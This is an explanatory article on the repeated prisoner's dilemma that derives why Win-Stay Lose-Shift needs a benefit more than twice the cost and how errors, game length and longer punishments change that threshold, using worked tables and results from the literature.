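# Win-Stay Lose-Shift and reactive strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma: how large must the benefit of cooperation be?

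## What is the game, and what does a threshold for cooperation mean?

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players in which each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both cooperated than if both defected. If they play only once, both defect. When the same two people play repeatedly, they can cooperate, because each can respond to what the other did before. Biologists call this mechanism direct reciprocity. Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak (2018) describe in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* how researchers have used it to study collusion, arms races, food sharing and much else.

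How well reciprocity works depends on the ratio of cooperation's benefit to its cost, and the literature gives several figures for the ratio required. Win-Stay Lose-Shift (WSLS), a rule that repeats a move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one, can maintain cooperation only if the benefit is more than twice the cost. Reactive strategies, which depend only on the other player's last move, can maintain it at any ratio above one. However, cooperation among reactive strategies usually needs a ratio well above two to evolve when new strategies appear rarely, according to Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*. The first two figures are for maintaining cooperation, while the third is for its evolution. The differences matter in practice if, as these three authors believe, many real opportunities for cooperation have ratios between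 one and two.

### One round of the donation game

Most of this work uses the simplest prisoner's dilemma, the donation game. Both players decide at the same time whether to pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b, where b is greater than c. A player who defects pays nothing and gives nothing. The table shows what a player earns.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | b − c | −c |
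| **Player defects** | b | 0 |

Suppose an hour of one colleague's time saves the other three hours, so b = 3 and c = 1. If the other helps, each colleague gains 2 by helping and 3 by refusing. If the other refuses, helping yields −1 and refusing yields 0. Refusing, or defecting, is better by c in both cases, so both defect and earn 0, though each would have earned 2 if both had helped. A larger benefit does not change this. At b = 100, mutual help would earn each of them 99, but each would still do better by 1 by defecting, whatever the other did.

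The benefit b and the cost c affect which of two strategies earns more only through their ratio, b/c, because doubling both just doubles every payoff. Many papers, including *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016), therefore set b to 1 and vary c between 0 and 1. On this scale, a cost of 0.5 means a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2, and a cost of 0.8 means a ratio of 1.25.

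### Repetition and mistakes

After each round, the repeated game continues with probability δ, so the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), which is ten when δ = 0.9. Tit-for-tat (TFT) cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, while ALLD always defects. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, two TFT players each earn 2 per round, for an expected total of 20. An ALLD player who meets TFT earns 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. TFT players do better with each other than ALLD does against them if (b − c)/(1 − δ) > b, which simplifies to b/c > 1/δ. When δ = 0.9, b/c must therefore be greater than about 1.11. Many models take δ to 1 and compare average payoffs per round over an endless game.

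Players also make execution errors, doing the opposite of what they intended with probability ε. A player who intends to cooperate with probability p then cooperates with probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). At ε = 0.01, a player who always intends to cooperate does so with probability 0.99, and one who always intends to defect cooperates with probability 0.01. In an endless game, errors also remove the influence of the first move, so models with errors often leave it unspecified.

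### Writing strategies down

A memory-one strategy is a list of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the last round (CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move first). A reactive strategy has only two probabilities, p if the other player cooperated in the last round and q if the other player defected. Every reactive strategy (p, q) is also the memory-one strategy (p, q, p, q), in which the player's own last move makes no difference.

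| Strategy | Reactive form | Memory-one form |
|---|---|---|
| ALLD, always defect | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| ALLC, always cooperate | (1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| TFT, tit-for-tat | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| GTFT, generous tit-for-tat | (1, q) | (1, q, 1, q) |
| WSLS, Win-Stay Lose-Shift | none | (1, 0, 0, 1) |

GTFT plays like TFT but forgives a defection with probability q, and more forgiveness is safe when b/c is higher. It is stochastic whenever q lies strictly between 0 and 1. The other four strategies are deterministic because they use only the probabilities 0 and 1. There are four deterministic reactive strategies (the one missing from the table does the reverse of TFT) and sixteen deterministic memory-one strategies.

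WSLS has no reactive form because its first and third entries differ, and so do its second and fourth. If the other player has just cooperated, a WSLS player who also cooperated earned b − c, counts that as a win and cooperates again. A WSLS player who defected earned b, counts that as a win too and defects again. The other player's move alone therefore does not determine what WSLS does next. After a payoff of 0 or −c, the player switches. In all four cases, WSLS cooperates if both players made the same move last round and defects otherwise.

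According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Rapoport and Chammah identified win-stay, lose-shift early in the history of game theory and called it "simpleton". It is also the fastest learner in the Pavlov family of strategies, which *Learning to cooperate with Pavlov* (Kraines and Kraines, 1993) described as adapting by conditioning "much as many animals do". Nowak and Sigmund renamed the rule and made it well known with *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993), which reported its unexpected success in evolutionary simulations.

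Changing a single entry in a strategy can greatly affect how often players cooperate. Grim, (1, 0, 0, 0), differs from WSLS only in that it defects after mutual defection. Baek and colleagues point out that when errors are rare, two WSLS players cooperate nearly always, but two Grim players rarely do, because both keep defecting after a single error.

### Ten rounds by hand

Suppose Anna and Ben both play TFT for ten rounds, with b = 3 and c = 1. Anna defects by mistake in round 4, and neither player makes another mistake.

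| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's move | C | C | C | D (error) | C | D | C | D | C | D | |
| Ben's move | C | C | C | C | D | C | D | C | D | C | |
| Anna's payoff | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 15 |
| Ben's payoff | 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 11 |

In round 5 Ben copies Anna's defection while Anna copies Ben's earlier cooperation, and from then on they take turns defecting, each in response to the other's previous defection. Without the slip each would have earned 20. Only another error can end the alternation, and that error may lead to mutual defection just as easily as to mutual cooperation.

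Two WSLS players recover faster. After the same slip, Anna has won 3, so she defects again, while Ben has lost 1, so he switches to defection. Both earn 0 in round 5, so they switch back and cooperate from round 6 on. Anna finishes with 19 and Ben with 15.

For longer games, a shortcut is to calculate payoffs from the players' long-run cooperation rates. Let s₁ and s₂ be the fractions of rounds in which two reactive players cooperate in the long run. The first player cooperates with probability p₁ after the other's cooperation and q₁ after the other's defection, so s₁ = p₁s₂ + q₁(1 − s₂). The second player's equation has the same form. The textbook chapter *Direct Reciprocity* gives the example of players with (p, q) values of (0.9, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.1), who cooperate in 9/16 and 7/16 of rounds, respectively. In the donation game, a player's average payoff per round is b times the other's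 cooperation rate minus c times their own. With b = 3 and c = 1, the more generous player earns 0.75 per round and the other earns 1.25.

Errors turn TFT into (1 − ε, ε), and the same equations show that two such players cooperate in exactly half of all rounds, however small ε is. Rarer errors lengthen the good and bad spells equally. But two GTFT players who overlook one defection in three cooperate in about 97% of rounds at ε = 0.01. The shortcut doesn't work for WSLS, because the next move depends on both players' last moves together, so we have to track the probabilities of all four outcomes from round to round.

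### How strategies spread

These payoffs drive a second process, in which a population of N players gradually changes its strategies. Each player meets the others and earns an average payoff. Players with high payoffs then pass on their strategies by having more offspring or being imitated.

Tkadlec and colleagues model imitation. A player picks a role model at random and adopts the role model's strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp(β(own payoff − role model's payoff))), where β is the selection strength. At β = 0, payoffs have no effect and the player switches half the time. At β = 10, the probability of switching is 0.73 if the role model earns 0.1 more and above 0.99 if the role model earns 0.5 more. Baek and colleagues instead use a Moran process, in which a randomly chosen player dies and the offspring of another player, chosen with probability proportional to fitness, replaces it. Fitness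 is 1 + w × payoff, where the weight w sets the selection strength, as β does in the imitation model.

Suppose everyone uses one strategy, the resident, and a single player switches to another, the mutant. Copying continues until the mutant has died out or taken over, and the chance that it takes over is its fixation probability. If payoffs made no difference, every player's strategy would be equally likely to take over, so the mutant's chance would be 1/N, or 1% in a population of 100. Selection favours a mutant whose chance is higher than that. A mutant with lower payoffs than the resident still takes over occasionally by luck, more often in small populations and under weak selection.

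Most studies also assume that mutations are so rare that each mutant takes over or dies out before the next one appears. In this rare-mutation limit, the population uses a single strategy, the resident, nearly all the time, and occasionally a mutant replaces it. If the set of strategies is finite, the fixation probabilities are enough to calculate how much time the population spends with each strategy. Stochastic strategies form a continuum, so researchers often simulate the process instead. They draw a random mutant, let it replace the resident with a probability equal to its fixation probability, and repeat this many times.

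### Resisting, displacing and prevailing

A minimum ratio for cooperation can refer to any of three things in such a population.

A threshold for cooperation can mean the b/c above which a cooperative strategy, once common, resists defectors. A rare ALLD player then meets almost only residents, so the strategy resists ALLD if residents earn more against each other than ALLD earns against them. The b/c above which this happens is the strategy's stability threshold, which is two for WSLS. A strategy that resists ALLD may still be vulnerable to other mutants. In a game without errors, ALLC players earn exactly as much as TFT players in a TFT population, so their number can grow by chance until there are enough of them for ALLD to invade. WSLS prevents this when there are errors, because a WSLS player who defects by accident against an ALLC player receives b and keeps defecting.

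A threshold can also mean the ratio b/c at which an initially rare cooperative strategy displaces defection. ALLD defects whatever the other player does, so each act of cooperation towards it lowers the cooperator's payoff by c and brings nothing back, however large b is. The best reply to ALLD is therefore to defect in every round, which makes ALLD an equilibrium at every ratio. It has one weakness, which Hilbe and colleagues describe. In a game without errors, a version of TFT that opens with a defection earns the same as ALLD in a population of defectors, so it can spread by chance and then let more cooperative strategies in. Otherwise, cooperative mutants can spread only by chance until there are enough of them for their gains from one another to outweigh their losses to defectors. A higher b/c lowers the number they need but does not remove their initial disadvantage.

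Finally, a threshold can be the ratio above which cooperation prevails in the long run, which depends on how often each strategy replaces the other. For illustration, suppose a population can use only ALLD or one cooperative strategy, and that one cooperative mutant in 1,000 takes over from defectors while one ALLD mutant in 100 takes over from cooperators. Selection may well oppose those ALLD mutants, since a neutral mutant in a population of 50 would take over one time in 50. The cooperative strategy resists invasion by that standard, but the population spends only one eleventh of its time cooperating.

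Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, found such a gap for WSLS. When WSLS and ALLD are the only strategies in a large population with rare mutation, WSLS resists ALLD at any ratio above two. But the ratio must exceed three for the population to settle on WSLS in the long run, and it must be higher still under strong selection. The evolutionary threshold, which is the ratio needed for cooperation to prevail, can therefore depend on the population size, the selection strength, the mutation rate and the available strategies. None of these enters the payoff comparison that gives WSLS its stability threshold of two.

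## Why must the benefit be more than twice the cost for Win-Stay Lose-Shift?

When one of two cooperating WSLS players defects, both defect in the next round and both cooperate again in the round after that. The defector gains a little from the defection but loses one round of mutual cooperation. In a long game, the gain and loss are equal when b/c is two. Comparing WSLS with a player who never cooperates gives the same threshold. Short games and errors both raise it slightly.

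### One defection

Suppose Anna and Ben both play WSLS and have been cooperating, and Anna considers defecting once before going back to the rule. In the round she defects, she earns b instead of b − c, a gain of c. In the next round both defect, as they did after the slip in the ten-round example, and each earns 0 instead of b − c. Both then return to cooperating, and the rest of the game is unchanged.

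Only two rounds differ, and the second takes place with probability δ. Anna's expected loss is therefore δ(b − c), and defecting does not pay if

δ(b − c) ≥ c, or equivalently b/c ≥ 1 + 1/δ.

As δ approaches 1, the bound approaches 2. It is 2.01 at δ = 0.99, 2.11 at δ = 0.9 and 3 at δ = 0.5, where a game lasts two rounds on average. A ratio slightly above two can therefore be too small. For example, with δ = 0.9, c = 1 and b = 2.05, Anna gains 1 now by defecting and loses 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945 in expectation, so she is better off defecting.

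Anna could also depart from the rule during the punishment, by cooperating when WSLS tells her to defect. She would pay c and get nothing for it, and because her move and Ben's would differ, both would defect for another round. This loses her money at every ratio. By the one-shot deviation principle, a standard result in game theory, a strategy that can't be improved by a single departure after any history of play can't be improved by a series of departures either. So when b/c is at least 1 + 1/δ, WSLS is a best reply to itself after any sequence of past moves, among all strategies, including those with a long memory. Game theorists call such a strategy subgame perfect. TFT typically lacks this property, which is why some authors, as Imhof and colleagues note, call WSLS "perfect TFT".

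The bound for WSLS is exactly one higher than 1/δ, the threshold for TFT to resist ALLD. The difference comes from what an offender does while the other player retaliates. To restore cooperation with a TFT player, the offender has to cooperate while the other defects, incurring the cost c without receiving a benefit. A WSLS offender defects in that round too and avoids the cost. Retaliation therefore leaves the offender worse off by b against TFT, but only by b − c under WSLS. In a long game, this penalty must exceed the gain of c from the original defection, which requires b > c for TFT and b > 2c for WSLS. A longer or less reliable punishment would change the penalty and therefore the bound.

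### Permanent defection

An ALLD player who meets a WSLS player earns b in the first round. WSLS then switches to defection and both earn 0. But 0 also counts as a loss, so WSLS switches back to cooperation and ALLD earns b again. WSLS cooperates every other round, which gives ALLD an average of b/2 per round and WSLS an average of −c/2. Two WSLS players earn b − c per round with each other. A rare defector in a WSLS population therefore earns less than the residents if b − c > b/2, which again means b > 2c.

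The table follows three players through six rounds against a WSLS opponent, with c = 1.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **b/c = 3** | | | | | | | |
| Plays WSLS | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Defects once, then plays WSLS | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| Always defects | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| **b/c = 1.5** | | | | | | | |
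| Plays WSLS | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Defects once, then plays WSLS | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Always defects | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 4.5 |

At a ratio of 3, one defection loses the player 1 and permanent defection loses 3. At a ratio of 1.5, one defection gains 0.5 and permanent defection gains 1.5. Permanent defection has three times the effect because an ALLD player departs from WSLS only in rounds 1, 3 and 5. In the even rounds, a WSLS player would have defected too. ALLD repeats the single defection at every opportunity, so the two calculations must agree on whether defecting is worthwhile. They also agree in shorter games, where a WSLS pair expects (b − c)/(1 − δ) each and an ALLD player expects b/(1 − δ²). WSLS does better when b/c is above 1 + 1/δ, the same threshold as for a single defection.

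Below the bound, other strategies can also exploit WSLS. When Baek and colleagues raised the cost past the critical point in a population of 100, mutants playing ALLD, Grim or (0, 0, 0, 1) could invade WSLS. After the first error, Grim plays much like ALLD. The strategy (0, 0, 0, 1) cooperates only after mutual defection. Against WSLS, it cycles through mutual cooperation, exploitation and mutual defection, and earns an average of (2b − c)/3 per round, which exceeds the residents' b − c when b is less than 2c. At b = 1.5 and c = 1, it earns 0.67 per round, compared with 0.75 for ALLD and 0.5 for the WSLS residents.

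When the benefit is less than twice the cost, ALLD also has the advantage however common it is, because it earns more than WSLS against both ALLD and WSLS. When the benefit is more than twice the cost, each strategy does better than the other once it is common enough, and whether WSLS can displace defectors is a separate question.

In *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Kim, Choi and Baek (2021) worked out the best reply to each of the 16 deterministic memory-one strategies when errors are very rare. WSLS is the best reply to itself if b/c is at least two. Below that ratio, ALLD is the best reply to WSLS. The only other strategies that are best replies to themselves are ALLD, at every ratio, and Grim, at ratios below three. Two ALLD players or two Grim players earn almost nothing, so WSLS is the only one of the 16 that can sustain cooperation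 in equilibrium.

These calculations assume that a newcomer knows how the residents would respond to a defection. Kim and colleagues also considered a learner who hasn't watched the residents long enough to see how they respond to errors. This learner sees almost only cooperation, so cannot tell WSLS from ALLC or from (1, 1, 1, 0), which defects only after mutual defection. A learner who considers the three equally likely does best to adopt WSLS only if b/c is above 4.5. At lower ratios, the learner expects to gain more by trying to exploit residents who may be playing one of the two more lenient strategies. Greater confidence that the residents play WSLS lowers the required ratio, but never below two, which is the requirement when everyone knows the strategy in use.

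The bound applies to WSLS, not to cooperation in general. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) simulated large populations with frequent mutation, and they cooperated nearly all the time at a benefit-to-cost ratio of only about 1.05.

### Other prisoner's dilemmas

The argument does not depend on the donation game. A general prisoner's dilemma has four payoffs: T (temptation) for defecting against a cooperator, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection and S (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating against a defector, with T > R > P > S. A player who defects once against WSLS earns T and then P, while a player who keeps cooperating earns R twice. In a long game, WSLS therefore resists defection if

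2R > T + P.

In the donation game, T = b, R = b − c and P = 0, so this becomes 2(b − c) > b, or b > 2c. If the second round takes place only with probability δ, the comparison is between R + δR and T + δP, and defecting does not pay if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P).

The numerator is what a defector gains in the current round, and the denominator is what it loses in the next. S does not appear because the defector never cooperates with someone who is defecting.

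Most authors assume a similar condition, 2R > T + S, which ensures that two players earn more by cooperating together than by taking turns exploiting each other. The donation game meets this condition whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. WSLS requires 2R > T + P, which is stricter because P is greater than S, and some familiar games fail it.

One of these is the best-known version of the dilemma, with payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used these payoffs, as do many later papers, including *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997). Here T + P = 2R = 6, so a defector who earns 5 and then 1 gets the same total as a cooperator who earns 3 twice. The discounted condition requires δ to be at least (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1, so defecting earns more in any game that might end. At δ = 0.9, for instance, the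 defector expects 5 + 0.9 = 5.9 from the two rounds and the cooperator expects 3 + 2.7 = 5.7.

Errors also tip this balance against WSLS. By the payoff formulas that Imhof and colleagues derived for rare errors, two WSLS players each earn about 3 − 5ε per round with Axelrod's payoffs, while ALLD earns about 3 − 1.5ε against WSLS. At ε = 0.01, each WSLS player earns 2.95 and the defector earns 2.985. Raising R from 3 to 3.1 would be enough to give the WSLS players the higher payoff, so results for WSLS in Axelrod's game are a poor guide to how it does when cooperation is more valuable.

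When the benefit is more than twice the cost, WSLS can withstand much more than a lone defector. According to Imhof and colleagues, Fudenberg and Maskin showed in 1990 that it is evolutionarily stable, in a sense adapted to games with errors, among strategies of finite complexity. Dal Bó and Pujals (2018), in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, dropped the limit on complexity and allowed several kinds of invader to arrive together, since strategies that fail individually may succeed as a group. They studied a very large population in which strategies with above-average payoffs grow. They proved that if 2R > T + P (b > 2c in the donation game), WSLS repels every mixture of invaders up to some fixed share of the population, provided that players are patient and errors are rare enough. ALLD and Grim have no such guarantee, because they never return to cooperation and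 so lose out to more forgiving strategies. The share of invaders that WSLS is guaranteed to repel shrinks to zero as 2R approaches T + P. In the donation game with rare errors, ALLD alone displaces WSLS once it makes up more than (b − 2c)/(b − c) of the population, which is half when b/c is 3 and 9% when b/c is 2.1.

### Errors and recovery

Two WSLS players recover quickly from errors because both base their next move on whether their moves matched in the last round, so they always intend to make the same move. If both intend to cooperate and one slips, their moves differ, so both defect in the next round and cooperate in the one after. That is why Anna and Ben, in the ten-round example, were cooperating again two rounds after her error. If one player slips during the round of defection, both defect for one more round. If both slip while intending to cooperate, their moves match and they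 cooperate in the next round.

The rule handles misunderstandings equally well. If Ben mistakes Anna's cooperation for defection, he switches to defection, and the game continues as if he had slipped. Boerlijst and colleagues examined another error-correcting strategy, contrite tit-for-tat, whose players track whether each of them is in good standing and accept retaliation after their own mistakes. It recovers well from slips, but if one player wrongly believes that the other is in bad standing, the two fall into the same run of retaliation as TFT players.

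A slip between two cooperating WSLS players leads to three defections: the slip itself and one by each player in the next round. Each player slips with probability ε per round, so a pair makes about 2ε slips and 6ε defections per round. Since each round has two moves, each player cooperates about 1 − 3ε of the time, or 97% at ε = 0.01, and earns about (b − c)(1 − 3ε) per round. TFT players with the same error rate cooperate only half the time.

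Errors do not protect WSLS from ALLD, however. A WSLS player still cooperates with an ALLD player in exactly half of all rounds, whatever the error rate. The defector occasionally cooperates by accident, so ALLD earns b/2 − εc. WSLS resists it if

(b − c)(1 − 3ε) > b/2 − εc,

which for small ε requires a ratio above about 2(1 + 2ε), or 2.04 at ε = 0.01. The bound rises because errors reduce what WSLS players earn from each other and barely affect what a defector takes from them.

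We can also find the exact bound for any error rate and game length. Suppose a player intends to defect when the rule requires cooperation.

- The intention changes the player's actual chance of defecting by 1 − 2ε, so the expected gain is (1 − 2ε)c.
- The chance that the two moves match falls from (1 − ε)² + ε² to 2ε(1 − ε), a drop of (1 − 2ε)². This is how much the intention raises the chance of punishment.
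- In the next round, players who both intend to cooperate earn (1 − 2ε)(b − c) more than players who both intend to defect.

After that round, the two cases no longer differ. Defecting does not pay if δ(1 − 2ε)²(b − c) ≥ c, which gives

b/c ≥ 1 + 1/(δ(1 − 2ε)²).

Errors have the same effect on the bound as a lower continuation probability, because both make it less certain that punishment will follow a defection.

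| Continuation probability δ | No errors | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 3.08 | 3.47 |
| 0.9 | 2.11 | 2.16 | 2.37 |
| 0.99 | 2.01 | 2.05 | 2.25 |
| Approaching 1 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 2.23 |

Shortening the game to ten rounds on average raises the required ratio of benefit to cost more than a 1% error rate does, but less than a 5% error rate does. The threshold of two is therefore accurate for long games with few mistakes and somewhat too low otherwise.

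### Exploiting unconditional cooperators

WSLS needs a high benefit-to-cost ratio because its players return to cooperation after mutual defection, even with someone who will exploit them. Returning to cooperation also lets them recover from errors. They gain a separate advantage by continuing to defect as long as it works.

A WSLS player and an ALLC player cooperate until one of them slips. If the WSLS player slips, it earns b and so keeps defecting. If the ALLC player slips, the WSLS player loses c and switches to defection, which then earns it b, so it keeps defecting in this case too. The exploitation lasts until either player slips again. At ε = 0.01, spells of mutual cooperation and spells of exploitation each last about 50 rounds on average, so the WSLS player defects half the time. Kraines and Kraines (1993) accordingly describe the strategy as retaliatory but not forgiving.

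The next table shows what a single player using each strategy earns in a WSLS population, in an endless game with b = 3, c = 1 and ε = 0.01.

| Player's strategy | How often the player cooperates | How often the residents cooperate with the player | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSLS | 97% | 97% | 1.94 |
| ALLD | 1% | 50% | 1.49 |
| ALLC | 99% | 50% | 0.51 |

WSLS players cooperate equally often with ALLC and ALLD players, but ALLC players incur the cost of cooperating in nearly every round and so earn much less than ALLD players. ALLC does worse than the WSLS residents at every benefit-to-cost ratio, including ratios of two or less. The disadvantage is smaller in short games, which leave less time for exploitation, but it remains. With δ = 0.9 and the other values unchanged, ALLC earns 1.59 per round and WSLS earns 1.95.

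WSLS players earn more than ALLC players in any mixture of the two, so selection reduces the number of ALLC players whenever chance increases it. In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, Nowak and Sigmund attributed the success of WSLS partly to this advantage. TFT lacks it. When there are errors, ALLC players in a TFT population earn more than the TFT players because they avoid long feuds, and Kim and colleagues found that ALLC is the best reply to TFT among the 16 strategies.

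This protection depends on errors. Without them, ALLC could spread by chance among WSLS players, just as it can among TFT players. This would make the population more vulnerable to ALLD, which earns b per round from an ALLC player but only b/2 from a WSLS player. A WSLS population can tolerate more ALLC when b/c is higher. With rare errors in a long game, a few ALLD players earn more than the WSLS players once ALLC makes up more than (b − 2c)/(b − c) of the population. This threshold is half the population when b/c is 3, but only one player in eleven when b/c is 2.1.

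## Can a changed rule bring the bound below two?

WSLS needs a benefit of more than twice the cost because its players punish a defection for only one round. A longer punishment lowers the offender's payoff further, so it deters defection at a lower benefit-to-cost ratio. However, players punish mistakes in the same way, so a longer punishment also slows recovery from every error. How much it slows recovery depends on whether players return to cooperation at random, which needs no extra memory, or use extra memory to count rounds and return together.

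### Returning to cooperation at random

The strategy (1, 0, 0, x) is WSLS except that the player cooperates with probability x after mutual defection. It is WSLS at x = 1 and Grim at x = 0.

Against ALLD, this player cooperates once, loses c and switches to defection. After each round of mutual defection, the player tries cooperation again with probability x, so there are 1/x rounds of defection, on average, for each round of cooperation. ALLD therefore receives cooperation in a share

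1/(1 + 1/x) = x/(1 + x)

of rounds and earns bx/(1 + x) per round. When errors are rare, the residents earn about b − c with each other. They resist ALLD if b − c > bx/(1 + x), which simplifies to

x < b/c − 1.

At b/c = 1.5, x must be below 0.5. With b = 1.5 and c = 1, ALLD earns 0.75 per round against WSLS. Against the variant, it earns 0.5 when x = 0.5, the same as the residents earn, and 0.43 when x = 0.4.

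The cost shows up when two of these players meet. At x = 0.5, each player in effect tosses a coin after mutual defection, and the two coins are independent. Both players cooperate in the next round with probability 1/4. With probability 1/4 both defect and have to toss again. With probability 1/2 only one cooperates, and the mismatch makes both defect for another round before they can toss again. If T is the average number of rounds from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, then

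T = 1 + T/4 + (1 + T)/2,

so T = 6, compared with 1 for WSLS. For other values of x, T = (1 + 2x(1 − x))/x². A single slip leads to 11 defections on average at x = 0.5, compared with three under WSLS. At ε = 0.01, two such players cooperate in 90% of rounds and two WSLS players in 97%. This loss also makes ALLD harder to resist. With 1% errors and b/c = 1.5, x must be below about 0.42 instead of 0.5.

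Baek and colleagues point out that neither ALLC nor ALLD can invade a variant with a low enough x, but a slightly more forgiving variant, (1, 0, 0, y) with y greater than x, can. We can see why by asking whether a player should wait one more round before offering cooperation. Suppose Anna plays in a population that uses x, and she and her partner have both just defected.

- If she waits, mutual cooperation starts a round later, which costs her b − c.
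- With probability x, her partner cooperates in the round that she waits. She then earns b, but the mismatch leads to another round of mutual defection, which costs her b − c, so she gains c on balance.

Waiting raises a player's payoff only if xc > b − c, or x > b/c − 1. The residents resist ALLD only if x < b/c − 1, but in that range mutants that return to cooperation sooner earn more than the residents. Selection therefore raises x to about b/c − 1, where ALLD loses its disadvantage.

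This pressure is weak when errors are rare, because the mutants differ from the residents only after an error. Baek and colleagues found that cooperation at intermediate costs rose considerably when they cut the error rate to 0.01% and drew mutants whose probabilities were mostly near 0 or 1. The residents that lasted often had a small x.

### The limits for all memory-one strategies

A different change to WSLS might do better. In *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Akin (2012) studied memory-one strategies that always cooperate after mutual cooperation. These have the form (1, p₂, p₃, p₄), where the last three entries are the probabilities of cooperating after CD, DC and DD. Akin worked out the conditions such a strategy must satisfy so that no opponent, even one with a longer memory, can earn more than the cooperative payoff against it in an endless game without errors.

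The proof starts from a simple count. In a long game, a player switches from cooperation to defection as often as from defection to cooperation, give or take one. This player abandons cooperation only after CD, with probability 1 − p₂, and resumes it after DC with probability p₃ or after DD with probability p₄. If v₂, v₃ and v₄ are the long-run shares of CD, DC and DD rounds, then

(1 − p₂)v₂ = p₃v₃ + p₄v₄.

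An opponent who exploits the player in a CD round earns c more than the cooperative payoff of b − c. The opponent earns b less than that payoff in a DC round and b − c less in a DD round. By the equation above, every DC round allows p₃/(1 − p₂) rounds of exploitation, and every DD round allows p₄/(1 − p₂). Exploitation never pays if these gains do not exceed the losses, which in the donation game requires

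p₃ ≤ (b/c)(1 − p₂) and p₄ ≤ (b/c − 1)(1 − p₂).

For WSLS, p₂ and p₃ are 0 and p₄ is 1. The limit on p₃ always holds, and the limit on p₄ becomes 1 ≤ b/c − 1, or b/c ≥ 2, the same bound as before. According to a table in *Controlling conditional expectations by zero-determinant strategies* (2020), WSLS makes v₂ equal to v₄, so an opponent exploits a WSLS player only as often as both defect.

At a ratio of exactly two, WSLS is a fragile equilibrium, because ALLD does as well against it as another WSLS player would. Akin calls a strategy "good" only if it meets both limits strictly, because an opponent can then earn b − c only by cooperating fully. Testing a cooperative memory-one strategy against ALLD and (0, 1, 1, 1), which defects only after mutual cooperation, is enough to show whether it is good. If it is not, at least one of these opponents earns b − c or more, while the strategy's player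 earns less than b − c.

Since 1 − p₂ is at most 1, the limit on p₄ allows p₄ to be 1 only if b/c is at least two. At any lower ratio, a memory-one player who always cooperates after mutual defection can be exploited, whatever the other three probabilities are.

In *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, Stewart and Plotkin (2014) found the same two limits, with strict inequalities, for cooperative strategies that selection never favours replacing with a mutant. They noted that the set of such strategies shrinks as b/c falls. If we fix the first entry at 1 and draw the other three at random, the strategy meets both limits 71% of the time when b/c is 3, 46% at 2, 21% at 1.5 and 8% at 1.2. Cooperation is still possible at low ratios, but a random mutant is much less likely to have a strategy that can protect cooperation.

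For general payoffs, the limit on p₄ is (1 − p₂)(R − P)/(T − R). With Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, WSLS is exactly at this limit, so a variant (1, 0, 0, x) with x below 1 should be safer. Zhang, Wu and Wang (2024), in *Adaptive coordination promotes collective cooperation in repeated social dilemmas*, used these payoffs in an evolutionary competition among the 1,296 memory-one strategies whose cooperation probabilities are multiples of 0.2. The most abundant strategy was (1, 0, 0, 0.6), though it prevailed in the population only 11.5% of the time.

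Akin's limits don't account for recovery from errors. Grim's entries after the first are all 0, so it meets both limits at every ratio above one, and no opponent can exploit it in the long run. But when two Grim players make errors at a rate of 1%, their cooperation lasts about 50 rounds on average. After that, both intend to defect until they both cooperate by mistake in the same round, which happens once in 10,000 rounds on average. Overall, they cooperate in 1.5% of rounds, compared with 1% for two ALLD players.

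### Punishing for a fixed number of rounds

Players who remember more than one round can coordinate when they stop punishing. In *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity*, Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2017) studied all-or-none strategies, in which a player cooperates only if both players made the same move in each of the last k rounds. WSLS is the case k = 1. With k = 2, a slip leads to two rounds of mutual defection, after which both players cooperate again because their moves matched in both rounds.

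A player who defects once against an all-or-none player gains c and then loses b − c in each of the next k rounds. In a long game, defecting does not pay if k(b − c) ≥ c, or

b/c ≥ (k + 1)/k.

ALLD gives the same bound, because it receives cooperation once every k + 1 rounds and so earns an average of b/(k + 1) per round. The bound falls to 1.5 with two rounds of memory, 1.33 with three and 1.2 with five. Hilbe and colleagues showed that an all-or-none strategy is subgame perfect above its bound, just as WSLS is above two.

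In a game that continues with probability δ, the later rounds of punishment are less likely to take place, and the bound becomes

b/c ≥ 1 + 1/(δ + δ² + … + δᵏ).

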